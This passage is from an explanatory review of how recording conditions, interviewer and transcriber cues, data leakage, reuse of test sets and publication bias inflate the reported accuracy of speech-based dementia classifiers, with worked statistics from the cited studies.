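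The same column of the table shows that the 82% on cleaned Pitt audio is 19 points better than guessing, while the 80.7% on ADReSS, though lower, is about 31 points better.

### File formats

Gauder and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in the ADReSSo training data. They used software to find the stretches without speech and trained a small neural network on those alone. They repeated eight-fold cross-validation with 50 random seeds, which reduces the effect of chance in how the data are split. The average AUC was 0.66.

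One possible source is the MP3 encoding. Sixteen of the control recordings have a constant bit rate (the amount of data used per second of sound), while all the patient recordings have a variable one. Gauder and colleagues found that the two modes leave different levels of background noise, most reliably between 14 and 16 kHz. That band cannot be the direct cue, because they had reduced the audio to a sampling rate of 16 kHz, which removes everything above 8 kHz. The encoding could still matter through differences at lower frequencies. But even a model that identified all 16 recordings and guessed on the rest would reach an AUC of only about 0.60, so other cues probably contribute.

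In a Spanish-language dataset from a clinic in Chile, 16 of the 21 patients had recordings with a low sampling rate, compared with 2 of the 18 controls. Labeling every low-rate recording as a patient's would be right for 32 of the 39 people (82%). Gauder and colleagues converted all the files to the lowest rate, but a model using only the non-speech parts of the recordings still reached an AUC of 0.75. The sampling rate is probably correlated with other properties of the recording device, which conversion does not remove. The result was similar when human annotators marked the non-speech, so speech that the software missed cannot explain it.

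In 2021, some of the same researchers published a wav2vec 2.0 system that reached 78.9% accuracy on ADReSSo. They now think recording conditions probably explain part of that result.

### The interviewer

Interviewers can also give the diagnosis away through what they do. Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, trained classifiers on the ADReSSo training recordings, with these best results in cross-validation:

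| Speech used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Interviewer and participant | 85.5% |
| Participant only | 82.5% |
| Interviewer only | 77.8% |

The number and length of the interviewer's turns differed significantly between patients and controls. Pérez-Toro and colleagues suggest that interviewers intuitively adapt to a person who is struggling, but could not tell whether the interviewers already knew the diagnosis. If the interviewers did know, the cue would leak the label. Even if they did not, a tool that relies on an interviewer's prompting would lose the cue in an app that people use alone. The best result from the interviewer's speech alone came from sound instead of words, so Pérez-Toro and colleagues also suspected differences in recording conditions. In the Spanish dataset, however, Gauder and colleagues found that including the experimenter's speech made almost no difference.

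Research on depression shows how an interviewer's words can reveal a diagnosis. In *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), named after a collection of English-language interviews, Burdisso and colleagues argued that the interviewer's prompts may have inflated published results. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues extended the analysis to three collections, training one version of each model on the participant's words and another on the interviewer's. In Italian interviews with 116 people, a language model reached an average F1 score of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. In the English interviews, the models focused on a few questions, such as whether the person still goes to therapy. The interviewer's follow-up question depends on the answer, so it indirectly reveals what the participant said.

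Results on new speakers were mixed. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the same type of language model scored 0.53 from the interviewer's words and 0.68 from the participant's, although a simpler keyword-based model did slightly better with the interviewer's words. On the test set of E-DAIC, an extension of DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic interviewer, the language model scored 0.56 from the interviewer's words and 0.40 from the participant's. Interviewers have less chance to ask revealing questions during a picture description, but repeated prompts to a silent patient leave similar clues in the transcript.

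### The same test on other clinical recordings

Recordings of dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles that produce speech, failed a silence test before dementia recordings did. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) tested seven published methods of detecting dysarthria. In TORGO, five of the seven classified 78% to 100% of speakers correctly from non-speech segments, but only 53% to 73% from speech. The patients' recordings were noisier than the controls' by about 6 decibels on average in TORGO and 11 decibels in UA-Speech.

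*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports a wider check of five clinical speech collections, none of which concerns dementia. DAIC contains interviews about depression, TORGO covers dysarthria, and NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL cover Parkinson's disease. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so for that collection the model had to identify where each recording was made. Jouaiti and Ma compared results from the full recording, the joined non-speech segments and the first second, which in several collections usually contains no participant speech. They used about 80% of the speakers for training and 20% for testing, and repeated each test after noise removal.

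These are the weighted F1 scores (averages across the groups, weighted by group size) for classifiers using wav2vec 2.0 embeddings:

| Collection | Full | Silence | First second | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised | First second, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| DAIC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| UCLASS (site) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
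| MDVR-KCL | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| NeuroVoz | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that much of the information predicting the labels lies outside the intended speech. They do not claim that recording cues explain all of the models' performance, and they did not identify which cues the models used.

The evidence varies in strength. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people, and differences between its scores mean little on their own, although Schu and colleagues found the same problem with a different design. About 76% of the DAIC participants do not have depression, and always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so 0.74 from silence is a small gain. In UCLASS, the recording site can be identified from silence, but this would produce a false diagnosis signal only if patients and controls came from different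 sites. MDVR-KCL seems to pass in this table, but with a larger set of hand-designed features, the score from silence was 0.52 before noise removal and 0.87 after it. That jump could be due to chance, since there are only 37 speakers, or to the noise removal itself.

The first second contained no detected speech in 85% of TORGO recordings but only 10% of NeuroVoz recordings, so a score of 0.72 on NeuroVoz may reflect the voices of people with Parkinson's disease.

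### Noise removal as a remedy

Noise removal cannot eliminate every recording cue, although Liu's result makes it look like a solution. The method lowers steady background noise but leaves echo, sudden sounds and the microphone's effect on the voice. It can also add distortions that depend on how noisy the original was. If the patients' recordings were noisier, the software alters their voices more, and a model can learn to recognise the alteration.

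The evidence that cleaning the audio reduces this bias is mixed. Gauder and colleagues found that no cleaning method consistently reduced it in ADReSSo, and noise reduction sometimes raised the AUC from non-speech audio. In the Spanish data, adjusting the loudness before reducing the noise brought that AUC close to chance. Sun and colleagues used software to score the background noise in each collection, with higher scores meaning cleaner audio. The original Pitt audio scored 2.73, ADReSSo 3.18 and ADReSS 3.59. The noise remaining in ADReSSo is consistent with its silences revealing more about diagnosis than those in ADReSS.

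Cleaning the audio can also make models perform worse. Sun and colleagues gave recordings to Kimi-Audio, a general-purpose audio model that they had not trained on the task. On the original Pitt audio, its F1 scores for patients and controls were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.66. On the noise-reduced version, the score rose to 0.73 for patients but fell to 0.45 for controls, because the model labelled far more people as patients. Models trained on uncleaned audio also did better in their tests on a separate collection, though that collection has only 56 recordings.

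Background noise can change a model's predictions even if it is equally common in both groups. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found no significant difference in noise level between patients and controls in ADReSSo. They then attached classifiers to successive layers of three pretrained speech networks and counted how many predictions changed when they added noise or echo to the recordings. In the most extreme case, with full recordings and a classifier on an early layer, noise changed 51% of the predictions and echo 8%. Their most severe setting made the noise as loud as the speech, which would impair any system, and the most accurate classifier used a later layer. But the changes were systematic in direction and appeared again in the held-out test set. Such a model may give different predictions for the same person in a quiet room and a noisy kitchen, even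 if noise did not inflate its accuracy on the benchmark.

### Habits of the transcribers

Transcripts avoid the acoustic problem, but they still reflect choices made by the people who type them. *Alzheimer Disease Classification through ASR-based Transcriptions* (2023) describes removing the special codes for fillers, false starts, laughs and coughs from ADReSS transcripts. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Comparing Natural Language Processing Techniques for Alzheimer's Dementia Prediction in Spontaneous Speech*, kept the marks for pauses and laughter. These marks record real behaviour, but a transcriber who knew the diagnosis might note hesitations more carefully in patients.

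Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026), in *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, measured how much the marks contribute. They fine-tuned a small language model on Pitt and on a collection of conversations without such marks. Removing the marks from Pitt lowered the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.78 on Pitt and from 0.84 to 0.82 on the conversations. Any clues in the transcribers' habits have only a small effect on this model.

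The choice of transcripts may matter more. Jiang and colleagues used 1,044 Pitt transcripts from patients and 247 from controls, and list them all as Cookie Theft descriptions. Pitt has only 309 such recordings from patients. The other patient transcripts probably come from tasks that the archive includes only for patients. In that case, a program could label every Cookie Theft description "control" and everything else "patient", and reach an average F1 score of about 0.72 without learning anything about dementia. Jiang and colleagues report higher scores on Pitt, up to 0.89, but 0.72 is a more demanding baseline than the 0.45 for labeling everyone a patient.

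### Checks for developers

The most direct check is a silence-only baseline. Developers join the non-speech segments end to end, run the complete system on them with the same training and test speakers, and compare the result with always guessing the larger group. They should use more than one type of model, because one may miss differences in the recordings that another detects. When Schu and colleagues tested non-speech from UA-Speech, one model classified every speaker correctly, while another, which used wav2vec 2.0 embeddings without fine-tuning, classified 58% correctly.

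An interviewer-only baseline should cover both sound and words. Training on interviewers' speech reveals differences in their behaviour, while training on participants and testing on interviewers, as Liu and colleagues did, helps to isolate the effect of the room and equipment. Some newer tools are designed to limit the problem. The monitoring tool *MindBridge* (2026), for example, restricts the interviewer's influence on the sample. A baseline that uses only the first second of each recording is the easiest check because it doesn't require separating speech from silence, but it is informative only if someone has confirmed that participants rarely speak that early.

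Passing these checks does not fully rule out that a model is responding to the recording. Gauder and colleagues warn that recording differences may be more noticeable in speech than in silence. Echo, for example, needs a sound to reflect. Measures such as pitch and speaking rate cannot be taken from silence, so a test on silence cannot examine them, yet noise can distort both. Adding noise and echo to test recordings, as Kopar and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem.

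If a dataset fails, Gauder and colleagues recommend using only transcripts or features based on manual annotation, or collecting new recordings under strictly controlled conditions. For new recordings, that means using the same room, device and file settings for patients and controls, and publishing those details so others can check them.

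## How does testing on a small dataset inflate accuracy?

Even when patients and controls are matched in age and recorded in the same room with the same microphone, a model's reported accuracy can be too high because of how researchers tested it. In a small test, chance alone can move the score up or down by several points. Data leakage, where information from the test data influences the model, usually raises the score, as does reporting only the best of many results.

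### Chance in a test of 48 people

Suppose a model labels 43 of the 48 ADReSS test speakers correctly, an accuracy of 89.6%. It would probably get a different number right on another 48 people. The 95% interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 78% to 96%, so the model could be wrong about anywhere from one person in twenty-five to one in five. For the ADReSSo baseline, which labeled 56 of 71 people correctly, the interval is about 68% to 87%.

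Some published intervals leave out the error that comes from the choice of test speakers. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, report 76.5% accuracy on the 71 ADReSSo test speakers, with a 95% interval of 74.4% to 78.6%. They trained the model ten times, each time on a different random resample of the training data, and tested it on the same 71 speakers, so the interval covers only the variation between runs. An interval that allowed for the choice of test speakers would run from about 65% to 85%, more than four times as wide.

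Small test sets also make it hard to rank models. Suppose a second model classifies 40 of the 48 ADReSS speakers correctly, against 43 for the first, and the two disagree about seven people, with the first model right about five of them. Seven tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the three-person lead is weak evidence that the first model is better. *ADReasoner* (2026), which describes a speech model that explains its predictions, reports 81.1% accuracy on a Pitt test set and a lead of about 5.3 percentage points over the next-best model. In a test of 48 people, that lead would be two or three people.

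### The same speaker in training and test data

Many Pitt participants described the same picture several times, at yearly visits. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* counts 548 descriptions from 290 people. If researchers assign these recordings to training and test sets at random, many test speakers will also be in the training set. A model can then recognise the person, by voice or by favourite phrases, and repeat the label it learned for them.

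A model that has learned nothing about dementia can still score well by recognising every speaker it trained on, even if it guesses about everyone else. In five-fold cross-validation, when one of a person's two recordings is tested, there is a 4 in 5 chance that the other is in the training data. The model would then be right about that person's recordings 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. The figure is 98% for a person with three recordings and 50% for a person with one. This calculation assumes that people keep the same diagnosis from visit to visit, which is true of most Pitt participants.

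The same thing can happen with a single recording per person if the system cuts it into short segments, as the ADReSS baseline does. Segments of one recording share the speaker, the room and the time of recording. Some teams also enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of each recording, such as copies with added noise. If they make the copies before splitting the data, near-duplicates of the test recordings end up in the training set.

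The clearest measurement of this kind of leakage comes from brain scans. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using two-dimensional slices of three-dimensional scans. They ran every experiment twice, once with all of a person's slices kept together in either the training or the test data, and once with slices from the same person allowed in both. The ranges below cover three network designs.

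| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

In the last row, Yagis and colleagues replaced the diagnoses with random labels, so the networks could learn nothing about disease and could score 94% or more only by recognising people. Among the datasets with real diagnoses, the small samples had the lowest accuracy with the correct split and the highest with the wrong one.

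The effect on speech is probably smaller when the recordings are a year apart, because two picture descriptions differ more than neighbouring slices of one scan, which are almost identical. Segments of a single recording are more like those slices.

Subject-wise splitting avoids testing a model on people it was trained on, because researchers assign people, not recordings, to the training and test sets. Some teams keep only one recording per person. The 2025 weight-masking study used each participant's last transcript so that the text would match the final diagnosis. This prevents overlap but discards almost half the recordings. Keeping all of each person's recordings in the same set uses more of the data, but a person with five visits then counts five times in the accuracy. Luz and colleagues criticised earlier Pitt studies for classifying sessions instead of people and warned that models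 could learn to recognise speakers. At least one of those studies, by Fraser and colleagues, avoided this problem by keeping each speaker entirely in the training or the test set.

### How common is leakage in Alzheimer's research?

In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) examined 44 studies that applied deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to Alzheimer's disease. Most used brain scans, and only a few used other data such as speech. The reviewers rated each study's risk of leakage, mainly by whether it had kept all of each person's data on the same side of the split between training and test data.

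| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Mean accuracy | Studies with an independent test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate (methods unclear) | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

Only 2 of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria: splitting data by subject, testing on an independent dataset, and controlling for confounds such as age and scanner type. One of the two, by Fristed and colleagues, analysed speech.

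The table is consistent with leakage producing the highest accuracies, but it does not prove this, because the studies differ in their data and tasks as well as their risk. The rating scheme is also new, and Young and colleagues say nobody has validated it. The experiment by Yagis and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed only the split. Young and colleagues cite one of its results, a fall from 94% to 66%, as their clearest example.

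The reported share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% (two of only three studies) in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The 2026 review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* still found that few of the imaging studies that fed slices or patches of scans to neural networks reported whether they had split the data by person.

### Features chosen on the whole dataset

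Speech software can compute thousands of features from a recording, and researchers usually keep only the most useful ones. If they choose them using everyone in the dataset and then run cross-validation, the people used to test the model have already influenced it.

Suppose a dataset has 25 patients, 25 controls and 500 features that are all random numbers. On any one feature, the two group averages will differ by chance, typically by √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.28 standard deviations. Among 500 features, the ten largest gaps will average about 0.75 standard deviations. A researcher picks those ten features and adds them up for each person, reversing the sign of any feature on which controls score higher. The gap between the groups grows to 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, while the spread within each group grows only to √10 ≈ 3.2. The groups are then about 2.4 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between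 them correctly classifies Φ(1.2) ≈ 88% of the 50 people.

Cross-validation does not reveal the mistake if the researcher chose the ten features using everyone's data before splitting it into folds. The features then already fit the people in each test fold by chance, so recalculating the cut-off in every fold barely changes the 88% accuracy. On new people, the rule would be right half the time.

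Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested this in a simulation. They generated 50 random features for samples of 20 to 1,000 simulated people, selected a subset of the features, and trained two kinds of classifier. Because the features were random, an unbiased test should have given 50% accuracy. When they chose features and settings on all the data before cross-validation, accuracy was well above 50%, especially in small samples, and was still too high at 1,000 people. Accuracy on a held-out test set was about 50% at every sample size.

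Using all the data to choose the features but not the settings raised accuracy significantly at every sample size. Using all the data to choose the settings but not the features had a smaller effect, which was significant at 56% of the sample sizes for the more complex classifier and at one size for the simpler one.

Vabalas and colleagues also simulated groups that really did differ, by half a standard deviation on 10 of the 50 features. No method could exceed about 79% accuracy on such data. The sound methods improved with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 people. The flawed method frequently gave 100% with fewer than 60 people.

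In speech data, many apparent differences are also due to chance. *Comparing Pre-trained and Feature-Based Models for Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) compared the patients and controls in the ADReSS training set feature by feature. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 87 features differed, eight of them acoustic. After correction for the number of comparisons, 13 remained, none of them acoustic. The corrected threshold implies roughly 500 comparisons, and about 25 of those would pass the usual threshold by chance.

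In *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection*, Niemelä, von Bonsdorff and colleagues (2026) ranked features outside the cross-validation folds, as they openly state. They computed 6,923 acoustic features and ranked them once, using the 108 ADReSS training speakers. They then ran leave-one-subject-out cross-validation on all 156 ADReSS speakers, so 108 of the left-out speakers had already influenced the ranking. For a separate test, they trained the models on the 108 training speakers and tested them on the other 48.

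The researchers chose how many features to keep in two ways. In the first, they tried every number from 1 to 2,500 and reported whichever scored best on the data in question, including the test set. In the second, they used a statistical rule that compared each feature's weight with its weight after they had shuffled the diagnoses.

| Classifier | Cross-validation, best number | Cross-validation, rule | Test set, best number | Test set, rule |
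|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme minimal learning machine | 85.3% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 85.3% | 80.1% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Ridge regression | 86.5% | 84.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |

The last column gives the fairest estimates, because nothing about the test speakers influenced those models. These accuracies are 9 to 22 points lower than in cross-validation with the same rule. Leakage probably explains much of the gap, but the cross-validated models also had more speakers to learn from (155 instead of 108). The test patients were less impaired than the training patients (average MMSE score 19.5 versus 17.0), which may have made them harder to detect. With only 48 test speakers, chance also plays a part.

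The same ranking affects their results on a larger selection of 291 people from Pitt, where the rule was 75% to 78% accurate in cross-validation. ADReSS was also selected from Pitt, so up to 108 of the 291 may have influenced the choice of features.

The remedy is to choose features inside each fold, using only that fold's training speakers. The chosen features may then differ from fold to fold, and a feature that is chosen in only one fold is unlikely to be a reliable sign of dementia.

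### Settings tuned on the folds that are then reported

Most models have settings that the developer fixes before training, such as how heavily to penalise complexity or how many features to use. Developers typically try many combinations and keep the one with the best cross-validated accuracy. If they then publish that accuracy, it is too high, because the combination scored best partly by chance on those particular people.

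Vabalas and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten data points made of random numbers. Their flexible classifier labeled two of the points correctly 81% of the time when it was fitted to all ten, and 50% of the time when those two were left out of the fitting.

The standard solution is nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another. In a ten-part version, researchers would:

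1. Divide the speakers into ten parts, keeping each person's recordings together, and set one part aside.
2. Use only the other nine parts to scale the features, select among them and choose the settings, comparing settings by a second cross-validation within those nine parts.
3. Train a model on the nine parts with the chosen features and settings, and test it once on the part they set aside.
4. Repeat the process with each of the other parts set aside, making every choice again from scratch.
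5. Average the ten results.

In the simulation, nested cross-validation gave about 50% accuracy on random data at every sample size, as a held-out test set did, but it used every person for both training and testing. The ten rounds may produce ten different models, so their average accuracy describes the whole procedure. Developers build the final tool by running selection and tuning once more on all the speakers, and the nested result estimates how accurate that tool will be on similar people.

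The main drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. The more complex classifier in the simulation had 49 combinations of settings. Comparing them by ten-fold cross-validation takes 490 training runs, and nesting raises this to 4,900. That is easy for small classifiers but takes a lot of computing for large neural networks. Nesting also cannot remove sampling error, so a result from 108 people still has a wide confidence interval. Accuracy can still be inflated if researchers run the whole procedure many times with different ideas and publish the best result.

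Later papers often quote an accuracy of 81.9% on Pitt, a result that has a mild version of this problem. Fraser, Meltzer and Rudzicz (2016), in *Linguistic Features Identify Alzheimer's Disease in Narrative Speech*, computed 370 features from 473 recordings of 264 people. In each of ten folds, they used only the training part to rank the features by their correlation with the diagnosis, kept the best ones and trained a classifier. Average accuracy was 81.92% with 35 features, 78.72% with 50 and 58.51% with all 370.

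The fall from 81.92% to 58.51% was caused by overfitting and is not evidence that feature selection had inflated the result. With 370 features and about 426 training recordings, the classifier had nearly one adjustable weight per recording. Selecting features inside the folds was a proper way to prevent overfitting. The remaining flaw is that Fraser and colleagues reported accuracy for the number of features that scored best on the same folds. This probably added no more than a few percentage points, since accuracy was 78.72% with 50 features.

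The age gap between the Pitt groups matters more, since an age cut-off alone would correctly classify about 66% of these recordings, making it more accurate than the classifier with all 370 features.

### One public test set for many teams

A held-out test set gives an unbiased result the first time someone uses it. ADReSS has been public since 2020, and teams still test new models on the same 48 people. Recent examples include *LSEAD* (2026), which uses a large language model, and *LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026), which uses ADReSS as an additional benchmark alongside the larger ADReSSo.

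Suppose 30 teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 75%. On 48 people, such a model gets 36 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(48 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 3 people. If the teams' errors are independent, the best of the 30 will score about two standard deviations above the average, at around 42 people or 87%. A single team has a 1% chance of getting 43 or more right, but the chance that at least one of the 30 teams will do so is about one in four.

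This overstates the effect, because all the teams test on the same people. Some patients speak so fluently that nearly every model classifies them as healthy, and some healthy people hesitate so much that nearly every model classifies them as impaired. The teams' scores are therefore correlated, which makes it less likely that one team will be much luckier than the others. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected best score falls to about 84%.

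But if the 48 people in the shared test set happen to be unusually easy to classify, every team scores higher, and comparing the teams will not reveal the problem. Teams also read which methods did well on these speakers, then adopt and improve them, so the field's methods gradually become tailored to these 48 people even if nobody trains on them. Ng and colleagues count this repeated use of the same test data as a form of leakage.

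Organisers can slow this inflation by keeping the test labels private and limiting how often each team may submit predictions. Once the labels are widely available, only testing on new speakers fully solves the problem. A high score on ADReSS is still useful evidence, since a poor model is unlikely to reach 90%, but the best published score tends to overstate how accurate that model would be on 48 new people.

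### The best of many models

A single team can create the same effect by trying many models and reporting the one that does best on the test set. The ADReSS baseline results allow an estimate of its size, because Luz and colleagues published the scores of all 30 combinations of five classifiers and six feature sets. On the test set, the scores ranged from 41.7% to 79.2%.

Luz and colleagues chose their two official baselines by their cross-validation results. Choosing by test score would have raised the reported accuracy from 62.5% to 72.9% for the sound baseline and from 75% to 79.2% for the transcript baseline. The sound model that scored 72.9% on the test set had scored 47.2% in cross-validation, slightly worse than guessing.

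The 25 sound models averaged 57.6% accuracy on the test set. If all of them had a true accuracy of 57.6% and made independent errors, we would expect the best to reach about 72% by luck. Chance alone could therefore explain the gap between the typical model and the best one.

Few papers list every model the researchers tried, so readers often cannot make this correction. Ng and colleagues describe a study in which 46 research teams received the same dataset and question and produced widely different models and performance estimates. Even if every team's choices are reasonable, published results will overstate accuracy if only the high scorers publish. Small studies will overstate it most, because their scores vary most.

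Researchers can avoid inflating accuracy by making every choice before looking at the test labels, testing one model, and publishing the results of the others as well. If training has a random element, they can report the average of several runs instead of the best one.

### Have language models already read the transcripts?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text included the Pitt transcripts, a model could have trained on the ADReSS test speakers' words before any researcher tested it, and splitting the data by speaker would not prevent this.

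There appears to be no published test of whether any model was trained on the ADReSS or ADReSSo benchmark data. *LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment* describes both benchmarks as controlled-access, meaning that researchers need permission to obtain the files. Automated web collection is therefore less likely to have picked up the whole corpus, but it could still have picked up excerpts in published papers or unauthorised copies.

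A second piece of evidence is the models' performance. *Beyond surface form* (2025) notes that early attempts to use models such as GPT-4 for this task without further training had limited success. A model that had memorised the transcripts with their diagnoses should have done very well. This is only weak reassurance, because a model may have seen the transcripts without the diagnoses, and later models have trained on different data.

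Having transcripts in a language model's training data could distort some methods even if the diagnoses were left out. A few systems measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is lower for text in the model's training data, so if that data contained more of the controls' transcripts than the patients', the controls would look more fluent than they are. A model may still legitimately use what it learned from medical papers about how people with Alzheimer's disease speak, because that knowledge would also help with new patients.

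Researchers could test for memorisation by giving a model the first half of a transcript and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) covers several detection methods and cites a paper on how well they work. If the model fails to reproduce a transcript, that would not prove it had never seen it. Testing on recordings made after the model's training data ends is more reliable, as long as nobody has published the transcripts before the test.

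## Does the published literature as a whole overstate accuracy?

A reader can rarely tell from a single paper whether luck or leakage raised the score, but the literature as a whole is easier to check. Both problems inflate accuracy most in small samples, so if they are common, small studies should report higher accuracy than large ones.

### Accuracy falls as studies grow

In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (2022), Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues looked for this pattern in three earlier reviews, including the one by de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues. Together the reviews cover 77 studies that used speech to tell people with cognitive impairment from controls. The analysis used 59 classifiers with a known accuracy and sample size. If a paper reported several models, Berisha and colleagues took the best one. They then fitted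 this line:

accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 (the last term only for impairment other than Alzheimer's)

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but its standard errors allow a check. In a regression like this, the standard error of the intercept divided by that of the slope roughly equals the typical log sample size. The ratio is about 4.1. In natural logarithms that means about 60 people, which is plausible. In base 10 it would mean more than 10,000, far too many for this literature. With natural logarithms, the line predicts these accuracies:

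| Participants | Alzheimer's disease | Other impairment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 77% |
| 500 | 77% | 68% |

A tenfold increase in sample size lowers reported accuracy by about 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 14.

Accuracy should do the opposite. A model that learns from more speakers is less likely to mistake their quirks for signs of disease, so its accuracy on new people should rise, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling. The ceiling depends on how much the speech of patients and controls overlaps. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, write this learning curve as:

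accuracy = A + α × n^β

Here n is the sample size, A is the ceiling, and α and β are negative, so the shortfall shrinks as n grows.

### How a rising curve can look like a falling one

Berisha and colleagues blame overfitting and publication bias. They use "overfitting" to mean both leakage within a study and repeated use of the same data by many teams. Publication bias is the tendency for high scores to be published while low ones are not.

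One set of values from the simulations by Saidi and colleagues shows how overfitting and selective publication combine. The ceiling is 78%, α is −1.24 and β is −0.76. Overfitting raises the average score by 0.45/√n, and scores vary by chance around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Suppose that teams with 50 participants publish only scores above 80%, while teams with 500 publish every score.

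| | 50 participants | 500 participants |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72% | 77% |
| Average measured accuracy, with overfitting | 78% | 79% |
| Average published accuracy | 85% | 79% |

As the amount of data grows, true accuracy rises by about 5 points while published accuracy falls by about 6. Readers of the published studies would conclude that more data makes the models worse.

### Other explanations for the trend

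Large studies may have a harder task. A team that needs 500 participants may have to recruit from several clinics or from the community, and so include milder and more varied cases. The regression separates Alzheimer's disease from other impairment but does not account for severity. Large studies may also rely on automatic transcripts because typing hundreds by hand is expensive. Either difference would lower accuracy in large studies even if no study had overstated its results.

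Taking only the best model from each paper also contributes to the 9-point fall. Suppose every team tries five models, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The best of the five will average about 85% on 50 people and 81.5% on 500. That would account for about a third of the fall, even if journals published every study. Several of the 59 classifiers use the same Pitt recordings, so the results are not fully independent and the regression is probably less certain than its p-values suggest.

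An experiment on brain scans shows that small studies can report high accuracy by chance. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (2021), Flint, Cearns and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,868 people, some with major depression and some healthy, and it reached 61% accuracy. They then imitated small studies by drawing small samples from the same data. Samples of 20 gave accuracies of up to 95%, and samples of 100 gave up to 75%. All the samples came from the same pool of people, so differences between patient populations cannot explain these scores. Small samples also gave accuracies as low as 35%, according to *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (2021), by Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues. Chance therefore raises the published accuracy of small studies only if low scores are less likely to be published.

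Competitions give more direct evidence of overstatement because they compare teams' own accuracy estimates with results on data the teams have not seen. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* (2016) describes one such competition, in which teams built classifiers for Alzheimer's disease. The teams overestimated the accuracy of all 29 entries, by an average of almost 20 percentage points. However, according to the paper, people may take less care over their own estimates when they know an independent test will follow.

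Overfitting and selective publication are therefore a credible explanation, but the regression alone cannot show how much of the 9 points they cause.

### Later versions of the analysis

An earlier version of the speech analysis, published in 2021 by Berisha and colleagues, used 51 classifiers from two reviews and also found that accuracy fell as sample size grew. Vabalas and colleagues found the same pattern in 55 machine learning studies of autism, and a review of more than 200 brain-scan studies found it for several conditions, including Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

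Saidi and colleagues reanalysed results from the same three speech reviews, so their study is not an independent replication. They tried to recover the true learning curve by estimating the ceiling, the overfitting and the publication threshold together. Their corrected curve for Alzheimer's disease rises with sample size, and many published results lie above its confidence band. However, they restricted the parameters α to between −2 and −0.5 and β to between −1 and 0, which rules out a falling curve, so the rise is an assumption of the method.

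They could check three of their estimated ceilings against later large studies, all of brain scans:

| Condition | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Later study | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The autism result falls outside the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the model in the large study could still improve, but it is equally possible that their ceiling is too high. They list no such check for speech.

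The trend can also be weak. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.22 between sample size and accuracy across 209 results. The correlation remained after adjustment for data type and how each study tested its model, but all these factors together explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy. The review warns against concluding that sample size caused the lower scores, since large and small studies differ in many other ways.

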